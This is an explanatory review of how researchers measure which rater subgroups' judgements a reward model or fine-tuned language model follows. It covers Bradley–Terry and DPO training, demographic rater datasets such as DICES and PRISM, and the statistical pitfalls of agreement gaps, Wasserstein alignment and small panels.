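# Measuring which rater subgroups' judgements a fine-tuned model follows

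## How raters' judgements enter a model, and three senses of following them

Developers train a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model so that it answers requests in ways people approve of. Much of the evidence about what people approve of comes from raters, who score a model's answers or choose between them, usually for pay. Raters differ in age, gender, ethnicity, politics and country, and groups of them often judge the same answer differently, especially on manners, offence and safety. The developer still ends up with a single model. Which group's judgements that model follows is an empirical question, but an ambiguous one, because "following" can mean at least three things.

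### From a choice between two answers to a fine-tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the ChatGPT forerunner InstructGPT, describes the procedure that became standard, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a rater marked as better. OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to shift the GPT-3 model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

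The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of answers y₁ and y₂. Then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of two points raises it to 0.88. To fit the scores, the developer minimises the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs, where r_w is the score of the answer the rater preferred and r_l is the score of the other. The penalty on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the average penalty is smallest when that answer leads by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the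 gap between the scores reflects the share of raters who prefer each answer.

The formula uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no predicted choice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores under different prompts therefore need not share a common scale. Any comparison of raw reward scores with a group's ratings across many prompts needs to account for this.

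Reinforcement learning against the reward model has a brake on it. The developer maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started from (the reference model, π_ref). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal solution:

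π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt and Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that just two answers are possible, that the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that the second leads by one point of reward. With β = 1 its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40; with β = 0.5 it rises to 0.65. In the first case the assistant still mostly gives the answer that raters liked less. The starting model's habits remain in the result as a factor, whatever the raters chose.

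Rafailov and colleagues then turned the equation round. Solving it for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and since Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it drops out of the difference r_w − r_l. The Bradley–Terry penalty becomes

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

which contains nothing but the assistant and its starting point. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developer trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. A researcher can still extract a score for any answer, because β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, but needs access to the reference model to do it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant method and DPO an increasingly popular one.

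### Why groups disagree, and what pooling hides

Politeness ratings differ modestly between demographic groups. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 506 people, from a sample matching the US population in sex, age and race, rate office emails from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). Their regression accounted for differences between the emails, so it compared people's reactions to the same text. Black raters gave ratings 0.19 points higher than Asian raters did, and people with a college degree gave ratings 0.15 points lower than people whose education ended with high school. Shifts of that size will not reverse anyone's view of a rude email, but they matter for close calls, such as many preference pairs with one brisk answer and one warmer one.

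Such a regression does not explain the differences. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, treat demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. They also found a wide non-demographic gap, between an in-house safety expert and a diverse crowd. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert on 34% of 350 chatbot conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert judged the conversation unsafe while the majority judged it safe.

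Ordinary training does not record these differences, because the Bradley–Terry penalty has no term for who the rater was. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting scores are the same whether two equal groups each split 70–30 or one split 90–10 and the other 50–50. Often there is only one vote per pair. OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but to save money only one contractor labelled most of the comparisons, so any disagreement about those pairs went unrecorded. Coyne notes that when several people do judge the same output, developers usually aggregate their judgements before training, for instance by majority rule. A group's influence under pooling depends on its size and on how strongly it disagrees, but the finished model does not come with a record of that influence.

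### Agreement, tracking and dependence

*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, a model's judgement matches a group's, whatever the reason. *Tracking* means the model's scores move with one group's ratings while the other groups' ratings stay fixed. *Dependence* means the model's behaviour changes when one group's training labels change and nothing else in training does.

An invented example shows how the three senses can differ. A developer trains a reward model on preference pairs labelled only by raters under 30, but the underlying language model was pretrained on text that leans towards the tastes of people over 60. On 100 new pairs, the reward model picks the same answer as the majority of a panel of over-60s in 80, so its agreement with the older group is 80%. Some of that agreement may be trivial, because old and young prefer the same answer in most pairs. To control for this, a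 researcher looks only at pairs on which a panel of under-30s split 60–40, and finds that the reward model's lead for an answer grows with the older panel's support for it. The model therefore also tracks the older group. Its dependence on that group is still zero, because the training data contained no over-60 labels that could be changed. A report that this model "follows older raters" would be right in the senses of agreement and tracking but wrong in the sense of dependence.

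Reward models trained on the same preference labels can still favour different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the same 77,000 or so preference pairs and identical settings. They then had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma-based model, the Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher and words about love and relationships lower. The gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and did not close. Because both models were trained on the same labels, the labels cannot explain the difference, and Christian and colleagues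 traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models.

More training data can weaken this effect. In the same experiments, roughly 100,000 or more pairs brought the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together, but Qwen-based models still differed from both after 100,000. The study compared models with each other on lists of words and involved no groups of raters. It therefore establishes the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a model's agreement with any particular group comes from it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a smaller sign of the same inheritance, with reward models ranking answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

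A close match between a model's answers and a group's opinions does not establish that the model depends on that group's judgements. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that several OpenAI models gave survey answers close to those of groups that resembled OpenAI's published rater demographics. They declined to conclude that they had identified the raters, because the data and workforce behind the commercial models were not public. They also found that models trained without human feedback gave answers closer to those of some groups than others.

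Pei and Jurgens were less cautious about an older set of offensiveness scores for Reddit comments. White raters' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at only about 0.4, which they took as a sign that the original annotators were probably White. They may be right, but each comment had 8.7 ratings on average from a sample that mirrored the US population, so about one rater per comment was Black. An average over one person is noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation.

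Dependence does not guarantee agreement either. A group that supplies a twentieth of the labels may measurably and repeatably shift a model's choices on a few pairs, while the model's choices still differ from the group's on most of the items the group cares about.

### Swapping the people in the prompt

A larger body of fairness research addresses a similar-sounding question, which is whether a model's answer gets worse when the race or gender of the person in the prompt changes. Demir and colleagues, for instance, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and trained models to give equally good answers wherever the difference is irrelevant to the task. A question about a female patient's follow-up appointment should get advice as good as the same question about a male patient.

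That test concerns the people a prompt describes, not the people who judged the training answers, and passing a test of one is no evidence about the other. An assistant could treat male and female patients identically even if it learned what counts as a tactful reply entirely from men. It could also learn from a balanced pool of raters and still give women worse advice.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) omits the swap and compares reward scores on texts that different groups would write themselves, using 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields. All eight reward models tested gave some fields higher average scores than others. This comparison also leaves out raters. Bradley–Terry scores have no common scale across prompts, so part of the gap may be an arbitrary offset between the fields' prompts.

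### What data the measurements need

To compare a model with groups of raters, a researcher needs to know who gave each rating and which groups that person belongs to. Several people from each group should also have judged the same items, because otherwise a difference between two groups' averages may only reflect that the groups judged different items. Most preference data lacks this overlap, and much of it lacks all three, but four public datasets come closer.

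DICES, from Aroyo and colleagues, consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. POPQUORN, the source of Pei and Jurgens's politeness results, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people across four tasks. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants filled in a detailed survey about themselves, then talked with language models and scored the replies on a sliding scale from 1 to 100. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, reuses 15 Pew Research Center opinion polls and contains no ratings of model answers. Researchers put the poll questions to a model and compare its answers with those of 60 US demographic groups.

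| Dataset | Items | People | Responses per item | Same items for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 (Aroyo and colleagues) | 350 conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | 123, or 104 after checks | Yes |
| DICES-990 (Aroyo and colleagues) | 990 conversations | 173 in India and the US | 60–70 | No, each person rated a subset |
| POPQUORN, politeness task (Pei and Jurgens) | 3,718 emails | 506 in the US | 6.7 on average | No, each person rated 50 |
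| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 68,371 scored replies in 8,011 conversations | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 1 | No, participants wrote their own prompts |
| OpinionQA (Santurkar and colleagues) | 1,498 poll questions | About 2,500 to 10,200 per poll, in the US | Up to thousands | Only within a poll |

DICES-350 is the best of these datasets for comparing groups on the same item, though an ethnic group's average on one conversation still comes from only 13 to 25 people. PRISM has by far the widest range of raters and the least overlap in what they rated. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one on whether God exists with seven religious and seven irreligious participants, but those participants did not all score the same replies. OpinionQA has the steadiest group averages, but it measures multiple-choice opinions, which may not carry over to the way an assistant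 writes.

A researcher can use any of the four datasets to measure an existing model's agreement with a group. Measuring tracking also requires ratings from several groups on the same items, which most of PRISM lacks. To measure dependence, the researcher has to control the training by fitting a model to one version of the labels, altering one group's share of the labels, and fitting the model again.

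## Agreement rates and opinion distances, group by group

The most direct test of agreement uses pairs of answers that people have already compared. A researcher scores both answers with the reward model and counts how often the person preferred the higher-scoring one. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, did this for nine reward models and compared groups on nine attributes, including age and religion. Other researchers put survey questions to a model and measure the distance between its distribution of answers and a group's. Both approaches give one number per group, and both can rank the groups wrongly for reasons unrelated to the groups' judgements.

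### Counting matching choices

Li and colleagues worked with PRISM, where any two replies that a participant scored for the same prompt make a pair. Write q(a) for the participant's score of reply a, and r(x, a) for the reward model's score of that reply to prompt x. For a pair (a₁, a₂), the participant's choice y and the reward model's choice ŷ are

y = 1 if q(a₁) > q(a₂), otherwise 0

ŷ = 1 if r(x, a₁) > r(x, a₂), otherwise 0.

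The agreement rate α(s) of group s is the share of all its members' pairs on which y = ŷ. To summarise an attribute such as religion, Li and colleagues take the largest gap between any two of its groups:

Δ = max |α(s) − α(t)| over all groups s and t.

Suppose a participant scores three replies 80, 55 and 30, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 1.9 and 0.4. The participant prefers the first reply to the second and the model ranks them the other way round, but the two rankings match on the other two pairs, so the agreement rate for this participant is 2/3. Now suppose three groups have 2,000 pairs each, and the model matches 1,300, 1,240 and 1,180 of them. The groups' agreement rates are 65%, 62% and 59%, and Δ is 65 − 59 = 6 points, which doesn't depend on the middle group's rate.

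Under this definition, members who talked more with the models contribute more pairs and so have more influence on their group's agreement rate. A pair of replies scored 51 and 50 counts as much as a pair scored 90 and 10, and a tie counts as a preference for the second reply. Pairs that nearly everyone would judge alike raise every group's rate.

### Nine reward models on PRISM

The nine reward models are openly available and have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each comparison, the table gives the range of the largest gap across the models, the size of the smallest group, and the number of models for which a chi-squared test found a significant difference between groups (p < 0.05). A p-value below 0.05 means that differences this large would arise less than one time in twenty if the groups did not really differ.

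| Attribute | Largest gap across nine models, in points | Groups compared | People in smallest group | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 9 | 43 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
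| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 6 | 95 | 8 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 7 | 43 | 8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most, and gender and education less. The evidence for location and ethnicity is fairly good, because the gaps are moderate and nearly always significant. The evidence on religion is harder to interpret. Two models, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, have religion gaps of almost the same size, 10.1 and 10.0 points, but their p-values are 0.22 and 0.00000005. The religious groups include 711 non-religious people and 458 Christians, but also three Sikhs, five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. Any test would detect a real 10-point difference between the non-religious and the Christians. Most likely, RISE-Judge's highest or lowest rate, or both, comes from a tiny group, where the estimate is very imprecise.

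Taking the largest gap makes this worse. If several groups have the same true agreement rate and equally noisy estimates, the expected largest gap is about 1.7 standard errors for three groups and 3.1 for ten. With 500 independent pairs per group and a true rate of 60% in every group, the largest gap averages 3.7 points across three groups and 6.7 points across ten. Part of the contrast between gender and religion in the table therefore comes from the number of groups and their sizes. The same problem affects education, where the gaps are about as large as those for age but only two of the nine models show a significant difference.

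Even the significant p-values are probably too small. The chi-squared test treats pairs as independent, but each participant scored replies in about 20 rounds, and one person's choices resemble each other. A researcher could avoid this problem by resampling whole participants instead of pairs.

Groups can want different things even when the gap between their agreement rates is small. A reward model can agree equally often with men and women, for example, by matching men's choices on some disputed pairs and women's on others. PRISM participants also reported how much they valued qualities such as creativity and safety. In Li and colleagues' tests of these stated preferences, the strongest evidence of any group difference concerned gender and safety, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, though the difference itself may be modest because large groups make small differences easy to detect.

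Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven worldwide distribution of raters may explain the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion. The audit can't test this, because public preference datasets seldom record who the raters were. Comparing individual models gives some hints about the source of the gaps. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b start from the same Mistral language model but use different preference data, and their religion gaps are 14.9 and 9.9 points. Two other reward models share a preference dataset but start from Llama and Gemma models, and their religion gaps are 12.7 and 7.8 points. The gap therefore changes about as much with the starting model as with the preference data, which fits the finding of Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. With groups this small, though, neither difference is reliable.

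### A gap can close because the model gets worse

Li and colleagues also tried to shrink the gaps with a method called FaRM. It trains the reward model to give equal scores to paired answers written from different groups' points of view, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters. For the Llama-based model, the average of the nine gaps fell from 5.5 points to 3.1. Its benchmark scores also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 on ordinary chat and from 84.9 to 73.9 on hard chat.

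The two drops can go together. For example, a reward model that gives every answer the same score agrees with every group about half the time, so its gap is close to zero, but it is useless to everyone. Li and colleagues point out that FaRM without its penalty could end up scoring answers this way. They report that agreement rose for groups the model had matched poorly, which would be a real improvement for them, and fell slightly for some it had matched well. Readers can see this only in the separate group rates, so a study that reports Δ should report those too.

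The answers for this training came from language models such as GPT-4o, prompted to answer a controversial question as a member of a group in at most 50 words. Li and colleagues scored such answers with a reward model, and those written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, while those written as a Buddhist averaged −7.23. Every group answered the same questions, so this comparison avoids the arbitrary offsets between prompts that affected Song and colleagues' comparison of academic fields. But the Buddhist answers were GPT-4o's imitation, and actual Buddhists might well prefer the answers written as a non-religious person.

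### Different people, different prompts

PRISM's design also makes agreement rates hard to compare between groups. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a re-analysis of the dataset, relies on the fact that the same participant scored all the replies to a prompt. Comparisons within a prompt are therefore sound, since a generous scorer is generous to every reply. But participants wrote their own prompts, so when the reward model agrees with Muslims less often than with Christians, the two groups may have different tastes, or the Muslims may have asked questions on which the model agrees less often with anyone.

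PRISM's conversations were unguided, about values, or about a controversial topic. Unguided conversations supplied 79% of the exchanges by people with some primary schooling and 40% of those by people with a bachelor's degree. If a reward model agreed with both groups on 70% of pairs from unguided conversations and 60% of other pairs, its overall agreement rate would be 0.79 × 70 + 0.21 × 60 = 67.9% for the first group and 0.40 × 70 + 0.60 × 60 = 64.0% for the second. Two groups with identical tastes would therefore differ by about 4 points, in the middle of the range in the table, because they had different mixes of conversations.

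The group with some primary schooling has only three members. Among larger groups the mix of conversation types was much more even, with unguided conversations supplying 39.9% of Christians' exchanges, 39.6% of non-religious people's and 41.4% of Muslims'. Conversation type therefore explains little of any difference between those three groups. Topic could still explain some of it, since of two people who chose a controversial subject, one may have asked about abortion and the other about gun control. The quality of the replies also varied. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* excluded 670 replies of fewer than three words, most from a single language model, and almost any rater and any reward model will prefer a proper answer to one of those.

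Comparing groups within one kind of conversation only partly solves the problem. Solving it fully would require every group to rate the same items. Without shared items, a gap on PRISM measures differences in how well a reward model serves groups on the questions they choose to ask. A developer may well want to know that, but it differs from how closely the model's scores match each group's preferences.

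### From reward scores to a spread of opinions

Opinion polls solve the problem of different items, because everyone in a poll answers the same questions. The difficulty is that a reward model does not answer questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gets round this by giving the reward model a survey question with each possible choice c in turn as the answer, and recording the score r(q, c). A softmax then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one:

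P(c | q) = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′)), where the sum runs over all the choices c′.

The previous section's formula for the ideal fine-tuned model reduces to this softmax when β = 1 and the starting model gives every choice equal probability. Elle's proportions are thus the answer probabilities of a hypothetical assistant fine-tuned on this reward model under these conditions.

To compare those proportions with a group's, Elle adapts the measure that Santurkar and colleagues designed for language models on OpinionQA. Most poll questions have ordered choices, such as "very good", "somewhat good", "somewhat bad" and "very bad". If everyone in a group answers "very good", a model that answers "somewhat good" is closer to them than one that answers "very bad". Common measures of the difference between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ignore the order of the choices.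 Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the choices 1 to N and use the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered choices it has a simple formula:

WD(D₁, D₂) = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + … + |F₁(N−1) − F₂(N−1)|,

where F(k) is the share of answers at choice k or below. The largest possible value is N − 1, so the alignment of two distributions over a set of questions Q is

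A(D₁, D₂) = average over Q of [1 − WD(D₁, D₂) / (N − 1)].

An alignment of 1 means a perfect match. In the example with four choices, the model that answers "somewhat good" scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the model that answers "very bad" scores 0. Despite the name, this measures agreement. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the formulation the field's standard metric, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies it to Asian public opinion alongside two distances that ignore the order of the choices.

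When the choices have no natural order, as with PRISM's replies, Elle uses the Jensen–Shannon distance instead of the Wasserstein distance. For distributions D₁ and D₂ with average M, the distance is the square root of [KL(D₁‖M) + KL(D₂‖M)] / 2, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no choice in common.

### Which groups came out closest

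Elle tested seven open reward models, mostly during 2024, so the results describe an older generation of models. On PRISM, alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, a reward model from Peking University's alignment group, to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's Pythia 7B model. The choice of reward model affected the score much more than the choice of group did. PRISM is a weak basis for this method because most of its prompts were scored by only one person.

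Elle used 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered choices to rank the groups from best to worst aligned for each reward model. The models' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). The best-aligned groups included people from the American South, those with less formal education, those with incomes under $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes were the worst aligned.

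Agreement between the reward models averaged 0.67 but varied widely by attribute. The models ranked income groups almost identically (0.91) and agreed closely on political parties (0.83), age groups (0.80) and marital status (0.79). They agreed moderately on political ideology (0.69) and religion (0.67), much less on education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30), and hardly at all on citizenship (0.05). On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. The evidence that reward models share a ranking of groups is therefore strong for some attributes, such as income and party, on one American survey, and much weaker for others.

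Elle also tried to move the reward models towards particular groups by adding a description to the prompt, for example that the respondent was born female. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without the description.

### The arbitrary scale of rewards

The softmax output depends on the size of the reward scores as well as their order. Suppose one reward model scores three ordered choices 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them 4, 2 and 0. Both rank the choices identically, but the softmax turns the first set into (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the second into (0.87, 0.12, 0.02).

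Now take a divided group, whose answers split 50–30–20, and a united group, whose answers split 95–4–1. The Wasserstein measure gives these alignments:

| Reward scores | Alignment with divided group | Alignment with united group |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Doubling the scores changes which group the model appears to resemble more. It also shifts alignment with the divided group by 0.14. For comparison, Elle's best and worst models on PRISM differed by 0.20, and much of that difference might come from the models' scales.

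If developers double all of a reward model's scores and also double β, the fine-tuned assistant comes out the same, but the reward model's alignment with every group changes. The scale does have a meaning in Bradley–Terry training, where a one-point lead predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. That prediction holds for a well-fitted model on the kind of answers it was trained on, but a multiple-choice option on abortion or automation is unlike most of those answers.

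Elle recognises part of the problem and gives the ranking of groups more weight than the absolute numbers, arguing that preference learning relies on rankings. But the ranking of groups can also flip, as the example shows. A reward model's ranking of answers also doesn't fully determine the assistant's behaviour. In the two-answer example of the previous section, halving β, which has the same effect as doubling every reward, raised the higher-scoring answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.65.

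### Why indifference looks like agreement with divided groups

If the reward scores are close together, the softmax is nearly flat, and a nearly flat distribution is close to that of any group whose members disagree among themselves. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give (0.37, 0.33, 0.30). The model's alignment is 0.88 with the group that splits 50–30–20 and 0.89 with a group that splits 25–35–40, even though the second group's most popular choice is the one the model scores lowest.

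Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this effect on a large scale. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 language models and recorded the probability each model gave to every choice. Many models favoured whichever choice was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the choices, the pretrained models' answers were close to uniform, whatever the question. Fine-tuned models' answers varied more, but were still closer to uniform than to the answers of the US population or of any state. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to uniform on only six of the 25 questions.

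They then repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA, using Santurkar and colleagues' own measure. The more evenly a group's answers were spread over the choices, the better aligned the models appeared to be with it. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that pretrained models were closest to lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and far from widowed people and those over 65. The closest groups had the most evenly spread answers among income, ideology and religious groups, while widowed people and the over-65s had the least evenly spread answers among marital and age groups. The spread of each group's answers could have produced that ranking by itself.

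Elle's results partly fit the same pattern, with people on low incomes near the top and people at the political extremes near the bottom. The same explanation would also account for why seven quite different reward models ranked income groups so similarly. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied the probabilities that language models assign to answer letters, and reward scores may be less flat, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for Elle's results.

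A simple check is to compare the reward model's alignment with each group to that of a uniform distribution. In the example above, this baseline is 0.85 for the group that splits 50–30–20 and 0.93 for the group that splits 25–35–40. The reward model is above the baseline for the first group (0.88) and below it for the second (0.89), which correctly reflects that its preferences are closer to the first group's. The comparison removes most of the advantage that more evenly divided groups have. It doesn't remove the effect of the scores' scale, which a researcher can examine by repeating the analysis with all the scores halved and then doubled, and reporting only the differences between groups that appear every time.

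### Placing a model among individual raters

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) try to locate a model among individual raters, including raters who judged different items. They tested how four small language models, two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, judge whether posts are offensive or hateful. These models assign a probability to each label, so the method doesn't need a softmax over reward scores.

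The basic quantity is a non-conformity score, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit one rater's label. For a text t, a rater's label y and K possible labels, it is

NCS(t, y) = (1/K) · [ (1 − p(y))² + the sum of p(y′)² over all other labels y′ ].

Suppose a model rates a post's offensiveness from 0 to 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A rater who chose 1 gets a score of 0.044, and a rater who chose 3 gets 0.244. A rater who chose 0 also gets 0.244, although 0 is only one step from the model's most probable label and 3 is two steps away. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this score does not account for the order of the labels.

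Lai and colleagues summarise each rater by the three quartiles of that rater's scores. They summarise the model in the same way, but use only its "ghost predictions", the labels that matched no human rater's label for the same post. They call the model's three quartiles the Ghost Annotator. They then measure the cosine similarity between the Ghost Annotator and each rater, and calculate the share of each group that falls among the quarter of raters most similar to it. If group membership made no difference, that share would be about 25%.

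Only one of their four datasets had a suitable balance of groups, a collection of 4,554 online comments with about 32 offensiveness ratings each. Whichever of the other three datasets the researchers used to build the Ghost Annotator, men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest share in the nearest quarter, at about 21–22%, and women aged 30–50 from Oceania had the highest, at 28–29%. The pattern held for all four models. Lai and colleagues note that under-representation among these raters cannot explain the African men's low share, because those men were the largest group. The researchers suspect that the models' pretraining data is the cause.

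The numbers support that only weakly. With 169 African men and 133 Oceanian women, the standard errors of the two shares are about 3.3 and 3.8 percentage points, so each share is only about one standard error from 25%. Among ten groups, the highest and lowest would normally stray that far by chance. The repetition across models and datasets adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same human raters appear in every comparison. The pattern was less stable when the Ghost Annotator came from the same comments that the raters had judged, with the share of African men at 27% for one Llama model and 13% for the other. Lai and colleagues found that the real similarity scores differed significantly from randomised ones, but that tests the scores as a whole, not the share of any particular group.

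It is also unclear what being near the Ghost Annotator means. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two sets of numbers and ignores their magnitude. A rater with quartiles of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a rater with quartiles of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore equally near it, although the model fits the second rater half as well. When describing the design, Lai and colleagues write that the Ghost Annotator can identify the moderators a model *least* resembles, but they treat nearness to it as alignment when presenting the results.

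The paper warns that its scores reflect "statistical misalignment rather than causal bias". That warning is hard to reconcile with its later suggestion that the bias arises before fine-tuning. All four models were instruction-tuned, and the study did not compare them with their pretrained-only versions, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of the raters and examples used afterwards.

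## Tests on items where the groups disagree

Two groups of raters usually prefer the same answer in most pairs, so overall agreement is a poor measure of which group a model follows when they differ. Suppose the majorities of groups A and B prefer opposite answers in 200 of 1,000 pairs, the contested items. On the other 800, a reward model picks the shared favourite 90% of the time, which gives it 720 matches with each group. On the contested pairs, it picks A's favourite 150 times and B's 50 times. Its overall agreement is (720 + 150)/1,000 = 87% with A and (720 + 50)/1,000 = 77% with B. Both rates are fairly high, even though the model picks A's favourite in 75% of the contested pairs.

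Write d for the contested share of pairs, s for the rate at which the model matches the shared preference on the rest, and p for the rate at which it sides with A on contested pairs. If there are no ties, a model that doesn't side with A on a contested pair sides with B, so

agreement with A = (1 − d)s + dp

agreement with B = (1 − d)s + d(1 − p)

gap = d(2p − 1).

In the example, 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, or 10 points. The gap cannot exceed d, so if two groups differ on 5% of pairs, even a model that always matches A shows a gap of only 5 points. A 10-point gap could equally come from a model that matches A on 60% of contested pairs when half of all pairs are contested, or on every contested pair when a tenth of all pairs are contested. A study should therefore report d and p separately. If ties are possible, the model may match neither group on a contested pair, and the gap becomes d(p_A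 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the rates at which the model matches each group on those pairs.

Looking only at contested pairs reduces the sample size. With 200 pairs, a siding rate of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and with 20 pairs the standard error is nearly 10 points. As with overall agreement, a rate near 50% can hide opposite leanings on different topics.

Pooling the raters can hide a poor match with one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model matches human panels well enough to stand in for an annotator, and applies it to DICES-350. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Two of the others failed only against Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, though, and passing 13 tests is harder than passing one even if the groups don't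 differ.

### False disagreement from small panels

The formula assumes that the researcher knows which pairs are contested. In practice, the researcher infers this from a few raters per group, and a few raters often disagree by chance. Suppose two groups hold identical views, and each member of either group prefers the first answer with probability 0.6. A panel of five has a majority for the first answer with probability

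10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

Two such panels have opposite majorities with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317 = 0.43. The table compares this with the probability for two groups that actually lean in opposite directions.

| Raters per group | Opposite majorities when 60% of both groups prefer the first answer | Opposite majorities when 60% of A and 40% of B prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
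| 5 | 43% | 57% |
| 25 | 26% | 74% |
| 101 | 4% | 96% |

With five raters per group, opposite majorities are almost as common when the groups hold identical views as when they hold opposed ones. Panels this small also miss real disputes, 43% of them in this example. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) similarly reports that three to five raters per item could easily fail to reveal disagreement about chatbot safety that a larger pool showed. False disagreements are much rarer on lopsided pairs. If 90% of both groups prefer the first answer, panels of five have opposite majorities less than 2% of the time. A carelessly chosen contested set will therefore consist largely of pairs that are close calls within both groups.

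The same problem affects *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which compares experts with crowdworkers. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so a group's majority choice often depends on the tie-breaking rule. Depending on that rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. To avoid having to break ties, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

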